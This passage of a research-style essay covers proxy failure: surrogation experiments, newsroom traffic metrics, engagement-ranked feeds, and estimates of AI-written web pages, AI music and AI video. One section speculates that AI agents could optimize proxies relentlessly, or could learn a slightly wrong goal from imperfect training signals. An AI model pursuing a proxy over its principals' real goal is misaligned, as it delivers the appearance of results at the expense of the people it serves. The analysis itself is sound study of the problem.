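A measure may also make people care less about the goal. Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers act as though a measure were the strategy it stands for. For example, if a company wants loyal customers and tracks loyalty with a satisfaction survey, its managers may start to think their job is to raise survey scores. Unlike the teacher in the multitask model, they may not know what they are neglecting.

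Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied surrogation in experiments where participants acted as managers. In 2012 they reported that participants surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than when it depended on several. The next year they reported that participants who had helped choose the strategy surrogated less. These results suggest that *g*, which Braganza's model holds fixed, depends partly on how an organization pays its staff and whether it consults them, though short experiments can't show what years of working to a target do to someone.

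### A general account and its critics

John and colleagues argue that a single mechanism causes proxy failure in offices, laboratories and even animals. A regulator, which can be a person, an institution or a process such as natural selection, rewards or selects agents by a proxy for its goal. The proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when it has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't advance the goal equally. Both conditions held when Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, paid typists by the keystroke, and some typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

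In this account, no one has to game the system. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to reach one. Speed is a proxy for health, and John and colleagues argue that selection has favoured newborns with exceptionally strong forearms. An infant whose growth has gone into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has developed evenly.

Pressure of this kind does not always lead to failure. If every school inflates its grades, the grades may still rank students correctly. Some proxies are also hard to raise without having the quality they indicate. John and colleagues hypothesize that proxies are more likely to diverge from their goals in more complex systems, but say this still needs rigorous testing.

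The journal published 20 commentaries alongside the article. The biologist Peter Nonacs objected to the claim that a peacock's tail can be a failed proxy for the quality of a mate. He argued that a peahen's true goal is successful offspring, and that a long-tailed father still serves this goal if other peahens like long tails, because he gives her attractive sons. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu thought it misleading to speak of goals and agents in a fully general theory, and recommended the language of control systems instead. He noted that drug addiction, which the article treats as a proxy failure in the brain, is a success for the dopamine system.

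Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) accept much of this in their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*. They say that no goal is the correct one, and that proxy failure exists only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent. They welcome Pernu's proposal as a research programme. They argue, against Nonacs, that it still matters whether a signal reflects anything beyond its own popularity. A population of peafowl that never started competing over tails would waste less energy and, other things being equal, be fitter on average.

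The reply preserves the concept but limits its use. If people can choose the goal, a critic can find a failure almost anywhere by picking a goal the system does not serve, and a defender can deny the failure by picking one it does serve. The theory is therefore informative only when someone names the goal before looking at the results.

### Programmers with AI and an output target

Software companies that adopt AI want to make software that people find useful, but code is easier to count than usefulness. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

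This is some evidence against the idea that people meet a target by producing junk. But with twice as many changes and a steady share reversed, the number of reversals also about doubled, and a change can survive because it is harmless, even if nobody needed it. Developers can also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller requests. The firm got the number it asked for without an obvious loss of quality, but neither figure measures how much its customers gained.

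In another 2026 study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The gain was smaller for measures closer to what people want from software. This could be because much of the extra activity served only the proxy, or because the extra code was good but had to wait for people to review and test it. In either case, a company that judged its investment in AI by coding activity would greatly overestimate the benefit. A target for tokens, the small units of text by which providers meter AI use, would be worse, because tokens measure what a company spends on AI rather than anything it produces.

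### If AI agents do the competing

In both studies, people still decided what to submit or release. Braganza warns that AI could optimize proxies more powerfully, and that it may lack the moral constraints and intuitive grasp of the goal that restrain people. He did not simulate this, so we can only infer what his model implies for AI agents.

AI agents could try many more ways of working than people can, and pass on a successful one by copying a file or a set of instructions. In the model, that would speed up the approach to equilibrium. Speed need not be harmful in itself, since the agents who could choose their own practices settled quickly and ended up further from the proxy, because they cared about the goal. Whether agents care matters more when the proxy is worse. In the simplified version, with an angle of 60° and *g* equal to *r*, agents who choose their practices add 0.87 to the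 goal per unit of effort, and those who inherit them add 0.71. Without *g*, both figures fall to 0.5. At 120°, the figures are 0.5 and 0 with *g* equal to *r*, and both fall to −0.5 without it.

The brake might also stop working. It relies on people putting less effort into work they find pointless, which puts the most proxy-oriented practices at a disadvantage. An AI agent can keep doing such work for as long as someone pays for the computing, and nothing in the model would then stop practices from shifting until they served only the proxy. Developers might restore the brake by training AI to care about the goal. Such an AI would choose better practices, and its speed would then help, because it could quickly search for ways of working that raise both the proxy and the goal.

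It is less clear whether organizations would keep using the caring AI. At 60°, with *g* equal to *r*, the practice it chooses scores 13% lower on the proxy, for the same effort, than the practice chosen by an AI that ignores the goal. A company that has to stay in the top 10% would be tempted to switch to the second AI. Its customers could prevent this by checking the work itself, and a regulator could by holding every competitor to the same standard.

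Training might also give an AI a slightly wrong goal, since developers have to rely on proxies, such as human ratings, to judge whether it cares. Suppose the proxy and the real goal are 60° apart, and the AI has learned to value something halfway between them. It would then choose a practice 15° from the proxy, whereas selection alone would have left people who cared about the real goal at 30°.

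## How advertising tied media to attention

A publisher that carries advertising has two sets of customers. Readers and viewers come for the articles and videos, often without paying, and advertisers pay to reach them. Economists call this a two-sided market because the amount advertisers will pay depends on how many readers and viewers the publisher attracts. Giving the content away makes business sense whenever an extra reader brings in more advertising revenue than it costs to attract and serve that reader.

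Advertising revenue equals the number of impressions (times an advertisement is shown to someone) multiplied by the price of each. A single publisher has little control over the price, which depends on what advertisers expect the audience to buy and how many other sites offer a similar audience. It has more control over the number of impressions, but to increase it, the publisher needs more people or more of each person's time.

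That time is scarce. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The web has since greatly increased the amount of information, but people have no more hours in the day. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that most users spend less than five minutes a month on the top 25 news sites combined.

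Advertisers pay to be seen, so what an article earns from advertising can differ from what it is worth to readers. Suppose a site earns $10 per thousand impressions and puts one advertisement on each article. An investigation attracts 10,000 readers who would each have paid $1 for it, and a celebrity gallery attracts 100,000 who would each have paid two cents. The investigation is worth $10,000 to its readers but earns the site $100, while the gallery is worth $2,000 and earns $1,000. Charging readers would bring revenue closer to what they value, but it would shut out those who can't pay. Revenue would also still not reflect any benefit to people who never read the investigation but live under a more honest government because of it.

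### Audience counts in the newsroom

Print journalists knew little about what their readers read, and many did not want to know. According to *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015), they took little interest in surveys or circulation figures, often pictured the reader as a member of their own family, and trusted colleagues more than the public to recognise good work. The web supplied far better data just as newspapers lost advertising income they had relied on. A bigger audience looked like a way to survive, and new software could show editors in real time which stories attracted readers.

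Petre studied Chartbeat, which sells such software, and two of its clients, the blog network Gawker Media and the *New York Times*. At Gawker, a large screen ranked stories by traffic, a public list ranked the writers, and sites earned bonuses based on how many different people visited. Managers based each site's monthly target on its past traffic, so a good month made later targets harder to meet.

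Gawker's writers repeated whatever had worked before and posted as often as they could. Traffic was so hard to predict that one writer compared posting to buying lottery tickets. A few posts got enormous traffic, and posting more often was the surest way to produce one. Slower reporting took time that could have gone into many short posts. A reporter interviewed for NewsGuild's *Click Goals* said that with a goal of 300,000 page views a month, you can't spend the whole month on a story that gets 100,000.

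This is the position of the teacher whose school pays for test preparation. Gawker's managers found it hard to reward the other task. They wanted writers to hold real conversations with commenters, so they told them to join the discussion under at least 80% of their posts. Writers could meet that target by typing "great point!". The managers then offered a bonus for good participation, but they had no formula for it, and staff used to judging themselves by numbers doubted that the bonus was fair.

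Some people at Gawker did not feel oppressed by the traffic count. Many writers told Petre that they had more freedom there than at traditional publications, and some had left and come back. When commenters abused them, writers took high traffic as reassurance that they were good at their job.

The same company's software had much less effect at the *Times*. Most reporters had no access to it, and editors who did mainly used it to confirm decisions they had already made. Reporters' yearly evaluations counted front-page stories but not online traffic. Petre attributes this partly to the paper's history, prestige and controlling family, all of which had long shielded the newsroom from commercial pressure.

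Angèle Christin's *Metrics at Work* suggests that money alone does not determine how much audience numbers matter in a newsroom. The book draws on four years of fieldwork and more than a hundred interviews in American and French web newsrooms, and compares a news website in New York with one in Paris. Christin expected the Paris journalists to care less about clicks because the French state subsidises the news media heavily, but they cared far more, as she told Stanford News in *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018). In New York, editors made important decisions from the figures, while staff writers treated them as a technical game that had little to do with their worth as journalists. In Paris, editors were ambivalent, but writers fixated on clicks as a sign of their influence on public debate.

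Two newsrooms are too few to establish a difference between two countries, but they show that a measure can influence people even without strong commercial pressure, if those people see it as a judgment of something they care about. Subsidy alone may therefore not free journalists from that influence.

Changing who pays can change which measure matters. Between 2015 and 2020, many American newspapers shifted their focus from page views to subscriptions. For *Clickbait Crime News?*, Ben-Menachem (2026) interviewed 58 crime journalists from 40 newsrooms, many of whom had worked under both systems. Crime stories did well on both measures, but reporters regarded success in page views as slightly shameful, while they felt that subscription figures rewarded the depth and exclusivity they already valued. Reporters whose stories usually did well could also ignore the numbers at times, and they kept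 covering jails even though few people read those stories. The findings rest on journalists' own accounts, and only a quarter of those approached agreed to talk, so they are better evidence of how reporters felt than of how coverage changed.

### What wins a click

The website Upworthy, founded in 2012, ran experiments to find the headlines that drew the most clicks. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story. They then showed the most promising ones to different groups of randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines that people saw over 205 million times in total.

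In relative terms, each extra negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. One more negative word would have raised the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. The choice among whole headlines mattered far more. For one story about cannabis, the best of four headlines had a click rate of 0.94% and the worst had 0.58%.

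Every comparison was between headlines for the same story, so the result can't be due to bad news being more interesting. We can be less sure that the negative words themselves caused it. Upworthy randomised which headline people saw, but its editors chose the words, and a headline with "awful" in it may differ in other ways from one without. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but could not adjust for every such difference.

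Upworthy's headlines used slightly more positive words than negative ones, which fits badly with the idea that editors seeking clicks fill the page with negative headlines. Click rates also fell as the site aged, which Robertson and colleagues take to mean that its style worked best while it was new. Audiences can learn to respond less to a style of headline, and publishers then have to look for another.

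### From headlines to feeds

An editor testing headlines picks one for everybody, while a social media platform chooses what to show each user separately, many times a day. Twitter, now X, originally showed people the posts of accounts they followed, newest first. In 2016, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), it introduced machine learning to put the posts it rated most relevant at the top. By April 2023 its system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post, repost it or stay on it for two minutes.

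Angry posts may appear near the top of such a feed because the ranking promotes them or because users follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) designed an audit to separate these explanations in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 American users in February 2023, they collected the ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown first and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about every post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

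The ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less than the newest ones, by 0.18. In Twitter's internal experiments, ranking had made people spend more time on the site.

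Ranking by engagement raised time spent and, very slightly, satisfaction, so the proxy did not fail overall. But it selected political posts that users said they would rather not see. The audit covered one platform in one month, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. It also could not detect whether people had started writing angrier posts because the ranking favoured such posts.

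Facebook's experience suggests that they might. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. It expected people to spend less time on the site but to get more from it. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, based on internal documents, that the new formula gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. Staff warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it got them more points. One Polish party estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

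According to the same documents, Facebook tried a partial remedy for posts about politics and health, but Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was unwilling to extend it if doing so significantly reduced the interactions the company counted. An executive told the newspaper that people will find ways to exploit any such formula. Leaked memos are a selective record, and the Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own conduct. Still, Facebook had chosen a measure that was supposed to be closer to its goal, and within a few years its own staff were describing how people had learned to score well on it.

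### Why use does not prove benefit

A platform might answer that people watch only what they want to watch. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, the idea that choices show what people value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) object in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a guest who empties a bowl of crisps may be hoping the host will not refill it. They model a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay.

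In the model, a user views one item after another. Each is worth *v*, on average, to the user's reflective self, and takes up time worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But there is also a probability *p* that the item appeals to an impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one before the reflective self can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The expected number of items viewed and the expected net benefit are:

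Items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those the user can't resist. With *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Much more moreish | 9/10 | 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
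| As moreish as users will bear | 9/10 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 14/15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two rows have the same engagement, but one leaves users no better off than staying away, and the other is 50% better than the original. The platform can't distinguish them by the length of a visit. If it makes the content any more moreish than in the third row, users stop coming because they foresee that a visit will leave them worse off. Engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero, much as it does when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account.

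If moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while. Suppose *v* is 1.5 + 0.4*p*, with the other values as in the original. Benefit then peaks at 6, when users view 11 items. A platform that maximises engagement keeps them viewing until they reach nearly 19 items, by which point their benefit has fallen to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self is right about what the user wants, which not everyone would accept. They also leave out the profit motive, so the problem they describe would remain on a platform without advertising. Their model suggests that a platform could get better evidence of what people want from how often they come back than from how long they stay, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. Some computer scientists have started to design recommenders on this principle.

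Even return visits can be misleading if people come back only because everyone else is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked active users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would have to be paid to give up their account for four weeks while others kept theirs. They then asked how much it would take if the other participating students at their university were also being paid to leave. Finally, they asked how much the students would value having all participants, themselves included, go without the platform. Real money was at stake because the researchers could act on the answers.

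| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Others keep their accounts | $55 | $47 |
| Others are asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone leaving | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that users would on average have paid to have the platform switched off for everyone. Of the active users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram would have paid something. The difference between the first and last rows is the cost of being left out. For TikTok it is $79, more than the $55 that the usual measure gives as the platform's benefit to a user. When asked why they used a platform they wished did not exist, users most often cited fear of missing out.

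Distaste for phones or technology companies does not seem to explain the result, because the same method gave map apps a large positive value. But the sample was far from typical. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in a study that might deactivate their account, and women made up a larger share of this group than of users generally. The researchers had also promised to deactivate everyone's accounts only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so doubt that the deactivation would happen probably did not create the result.

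Each of these users is acting rationally by staying while the others do, so better self-control would not help them. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in a policy paper, *Product market traps in social media*, that a company in such a market can increase demand by making life worse for people who stay away, for example with features that shut out anyone without an account. They favour regulating such features in particular.

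### The case for counting engagement

Engagement measures have serious defenders, partly because the alternative in a newsroom is the judgement of editors. Petre describes the argument that traffic figures made the news more democratic because a few people no longer decided which events mattered. Print-era habits give that argument some force, since a reporter who writes for an imagined relative may neglect readers unlike that relative. Anne Saker, a reporter at the *Cincinnati Enquirer*, told the NewsGuild that smart journalists would use the figures to their advantage. Christin adds that popular stories can pay for serious ones.

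Asking people what they want has its own problems. Few users answer surveys, so platforms get little data. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of each user's ten highest-rated posts out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it removed posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not shut out the other side. They had only those twenty or so posts per person to work with, half of them already chosen for engagement, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

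Engagement is good evidence of what people will look at, and an editor who ignores it has to guess. It is much weaker evidence of whether they are glad they looked, and little evidence of whether they learned anything.

### Testing other ranking rules

The simplest alternative is to stop ranking and show the newest posts first. In experiments around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested this and also tested showing people fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of the changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes. A 2026 study of X that switched users between ranked and chronological feeds also found no change in hostility between parties.

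Other researchers have replaced the engagement ranking with a different one. In the largest such test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues recruited 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that could rearrange, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, a control group saw the platforms' normal feeds and the others saw feeds altered by one of five rules. Some of the rules used bridging, or favouring posts that can appeal across a divide. One rule moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and a second did this while also moving down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats should find valuable. A fourth added posts that defied political stereotypes, and a fifth added articles from reliable news sources.

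Across all five rules, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change equals roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmly toward their own party. The effect was only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes, so chance is a real possibility. Two earlier experiments that changed what people saw in their feeds found reductions of 2.1 and 0.96 points, which makes chance less likely.

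The effect on engagement was small and not always negative. Participants spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X had already been getting as much attention as it could, an outsider's rule should not have increased the time people spent there. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for business and what is good for society.

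However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Most of the decline came from the rules that added news or challenged stereotypes. The rule that moved bridging posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five. None of the rules improved well-being or knowledge of the news, not even the one that filled up to 15% of the feed with news.

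*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a 2026 field experiment on the social network Bluesky, tested an alternative algorithm. According to a summary of the study, the algorithm gave users a more accurate idea of what other people consider normal without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

Such rules have become practical largely because language models can now judge posts by qualities that nobody could previously check at scale. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, a model predicted which posts would appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and its prediction was a new proxy, used in place of approval by a panel from both parties. The extension changed what only a few thousand people saw on their computers, so nobody had a reason to write posts for it. If a platform adopted such a rule for everyone, politicians and publishers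 would adapt. Stray and colleagues expect them to become more constructive, but they might also learn what scores well, as they did on Facebook after 2018.

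## Machine-made content: its share of supply and of attention

Advertisers pay for attention, so human creators lose advertising income only if AI takes some of their audience, or appears to. AI's share of attention therefore matters more to them than its share of supply, but researchers mostly measure supply. Anyone can sample a public archive of the web and estimate how much of it AI wrote. Platforms keep most viewing and listening records private, and they also decide what people see.

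### How much of the web AI writes

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, published *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* in August 2026. For this study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 through Open Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of all the pages, but on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The 10% figure includes many pages too old for AI to have written. The 35% figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. According to Pew's methodology, just 10% to 15% of pages have one, and they are not a random subset.

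*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar figure by a different method, estimating that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published sites by mid-2025. It used the earliest copy of each page saved by the Internet Archive, which gives a better idea of when the page first appeared. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the search-marketing firm Graphite estimated that about half of new articles since early 2025 were mainly AI-written.

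The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors.

| Study | Pages sampled | What counts as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, any age, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | Written or substantially edited by AI | 35% |
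| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, mid-2025 | Written by AI or with its help | About 35% |
| Graphite | English articles and listicles, new in early 2026 | More than half AI text | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, any age, August 2026 | Written or edited by AI | 24% |

Graphite's figure is the highest even though its definition is among the strictest, so the difference probably comes from the sample. Graphite sampled articles and listicles, which companies mass-produce to attract search traffic, and left out shop pages, contact details and most of the rest of the web. Its three detectors each flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed fewer than 2% of test articles that AI had written. Errors that small would barely change an estimate of 50%, but Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that people had then rewritten.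 Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* adds that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, the archive Graphite sampled, so human articles may be more common than they are in the sample.

The gap between Pew's estimate and that of Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain. Both used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of English-only pages at 33%, about three times Pew's figure. Detector error alone would explain the gap only if Open Pangram missed about seven in ten AI pages. A commercial version from the same company missed fewer than 2% of Graphite's test articles, though edited text is easier to miss. The choice of text may matter more. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and similar material before scoring and dropped pages with little text left, while Pew scored the full text. Pew also set its own cutoff for what to count as AI.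 It is unclear how much each choice contributes, so the share for English pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

The studies also seem to conflict on whether AI writing is still spreading. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then stayed near 50% for five quarters. Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If AI's share of new pages were constant, its share of all pages should rise more and more slowly as it approached that level. Both findings can be right if people are publishing or replacing pages faster, or if AI is spreading on pages that Graphite does not count. The second explanation fits the finding that nearly four-fifths of the growth came from the sites with the weakest links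 to the rest of the web, which include those of dog walkers, roofing contractors and other small businesses.

A large amount of AI text does not by itself show that readers are worse informed. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and about twice as positive in tone. They found no significant evidence that the web had become less accurate or more uniform in style as AI text spread, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed leaned toward believing that style had become more uniform. Their test compared only 33 monthly samples, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.34 to count as significant, and the test could easily have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

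### Who comes across AI-written pages

Search results give a rough guide to which pages people see. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. AI had written 14% of the articles in those results, but only 7% of those in first place. It had written 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited in their answers. Graphite's *AI Content & Search* found that pages with mostly AI text made up 12% of search results and pages written entirely by AI about 3%.

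The true figures for June 2025 may be lower still. The detector in that study wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. Correcting for both errors reduces the 14% to about 10%, and the 7% in first place to about 3%.

Google can also show articles from before ChatGPT, so AI's share of everything it could have shown was well below half. Comparing these figures with AI's 50% share of new articles would therefore make AI writing seem to do worse in search than it does. In a fairer test, Graphite picked one AI page and one human page at random for the same search term, and the human pages tended to rank higher. This may still be due to the age and reputation of the sites rather than the writing. Graphite did not measure how many people visited the pages, though it suspects that AI articles get less traffic.

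Links between sites give another rough guide to what people see. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites by PageRank, which estimates how much time someone following links at random would spend on each site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group, which includes WordPress and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% in the lowest-ranked. Weighting each group by PageRank instead of its number of pages lowers AI's share of the web from 24% to between 16% and 21%. Real readers do not follow links at random, but newspapers show a similar pattern. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025 that detected AI use in about 9% of articles, mostly at small local outlets.

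### Music that few people play

Deezer, a French music streaming service, is unusual in publishing estimates of AI's share of both uploads and listening. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) puts AI's share of uploads at about 10% in January 2025, when Deezer started counting. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the service was receiving about 90,000 AI tracks a day by June 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

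AI tracks attract only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. The company judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If the 85% still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

AI's share of Deezer's catalogue is smaller than its share of new uploads, because the catalogue includes decades of older music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (Paste) gives the catalogue's size as 120 million songs, so AI tracks may make up a quarter to a third of it. If so, by the formula that links supply share to attention share, the average AI track gets at most about a hundredth as much genuine listening as the average human track.

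Since 2025, Deezer has kept detected AI tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, so people come across them mainly by searching, following a link or importing a playlist. The company gives this exclusion as the reason for the low share. A human musician excluded in the same way would also lose listeners, so the low share does not show that listeners reject AI music.

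People who joined Deezer from other services suggest what happens without this rule. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that in October 2026 about 57% of more than 53,000 new subscribers already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. They may well be unable to tell, since 97% of respondents in an earlier survey failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song.

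But 57% is a share of people, not of listening, and very little AI music is needed to produce it. Suppose everyone has 500 saved tracks and AI tracks are spread among them at random. If just one saved track in 600 were AI-made, 57% of people would have at least one. The figure shows that AI music reaches many listeners without their knowing it, but its share of listening could still be tiny.

Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes survey research by the data company Luminate that found interest in AI music fell over six months, though about a third of respondents were indifferent. Such answers may not predict what people do when they cannot tell that a track is AI-made. To find out, a platform would have to recommend AI tracks to some randomly chosen listeners and not to others, then compare how often each group skipped, saved and replayed the tracks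 they heard.

### When the audience is automated too

An AI track can reduce what musicians earn even if nobody listens to it. Many streaming services divide a pool of money according to each track's share of streams. Suppose a pool of €1,000,000 would pay for 100 million streams of human music, or one cent per stream. If bots then play AI tracks 2 million times, the total rises to 102 million streams and the AI tracks receive 2/102 of the pool, about €19,600. The rate per stream falls to about 0.98 cents, so a musician with a million streams gets roughly €9,804 instead of €10,000.

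In this example, human musicians lose 2% of their income even though they keep all their listeners. If the service identifies 85% of the fake streams and doesn't count them, the AI tracks get about €3,000 instead. The musicians' loss depends on how many fake streams the service misses, not on how many AI tracks it receives.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, automated both the supply of songs and their audience. According to the 2024 federal indictment, he worked out that 1,040 bot accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent per stream, that would bring in about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Prosecutors said the scheme earned him more than $10 million in royalties over several years. He pleaded guilty in 2026 to a scheme involving hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, according to the law firm Venable (2026).

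He needed so many songs to avoid fraud detection. If an unknown artist's only song suddenly got 661,440 plays a day, someone would investigate. Spread over 200,000 songs, the same plays come to about three per song per day, which looks normal for an obscure song. Because the songs' purpose was to hide fake plays, they did not have to please anyone. This helps explain how AI can supply half of a service's new music while people hardly listen to it.

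### AI video in the feed

Far less information is available for video, and some of the most quoted figures measure neither AI's share of supply nor its share of attention. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised services will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos from text prompts in 2026. Most of the lower figure comes from companies' own statements, and a single product, Grok Imagine, accounts for 3.8 billion. The total includes videos that are never posted, so it is a poor measure of AI's share of any platform. Public feeds are much smaller. The researchers recorded 3.3 million public videos in 54 days on Sora, OpenAI's video service, shortly before the company closed it.

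AI's share of the videos that platforms show to new users is closer to its share of attention. The video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 short videos in its feed. AI had made 104 of them, or 21%, as The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reports. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a later Kapwing study of 10,742 TikTok videos, slop (low-quality AI content made to collect views) made up 59% of what new accounts saw. Slop was most concentrated in material for children. The News International's *60% of TikTok's feed is now AI slop, report finds* (2026) says that people had made only three of 100 videos tagged #cartoonkids.

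A new account has no viewing history to shape its feed. Regular users may see much less AI video, or more if they watch it to the end. The YouTube figure comes from one account, and what counts as slop is partly a matter of taste. The two studies were months apart, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 21% and 59% is due to the platforms and how much to the spread of AI video. Neither figure accounts for how long people watched.

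AI slop is much rarer among established channels. *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*, a news report on the same Kapwing research, says the company examined the top 100 channels in every country, 15,000 in all. Of these, 278, or under 2%, posted only AI slop. Together they had more than 63 billion views and were earning an estimated $117 million a year. Net Influencer's *AI-generated content accounts for third of YouTube Shorts feed, Kapwing research shows* adds that analysts sorted the channels by hand, using data from October 2025. The count excludes channels that mix AI videos with others, so it underestimates AI's presence among popular channels.

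The estimated earnings show why people keep making such videos. The 278 channels average about $420,000 a year each, and the top ten take nearly 30% of the total. Kapwing looked only at channels that had already succeeded, so most people who try will earn far less. The journalist Max Read, cited by The Decoder, says most producers live in countries such as India, Kenya and Vietnam, where typical wages are below what a YouTube channel can earn. When each video costs little to make, even a small chance of success can make posting many of them worthwhile.

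### What human creators lose

None of these figures directly measures displacement, which is the difference between what human creators earn now and what they would have earned without AI. If the owner of the YouTube account whose feed was 21% AI watches 100 videos with or without AI in the feed, human creators lose 21 views. If the AI videos keep the owner watching for longer, the loss is smaller, and it disappears at about 127 videos, because about 100 of those are human-made. The AI videos might also have replaced some low-quality human videos, in which case makers of better ones lost little.

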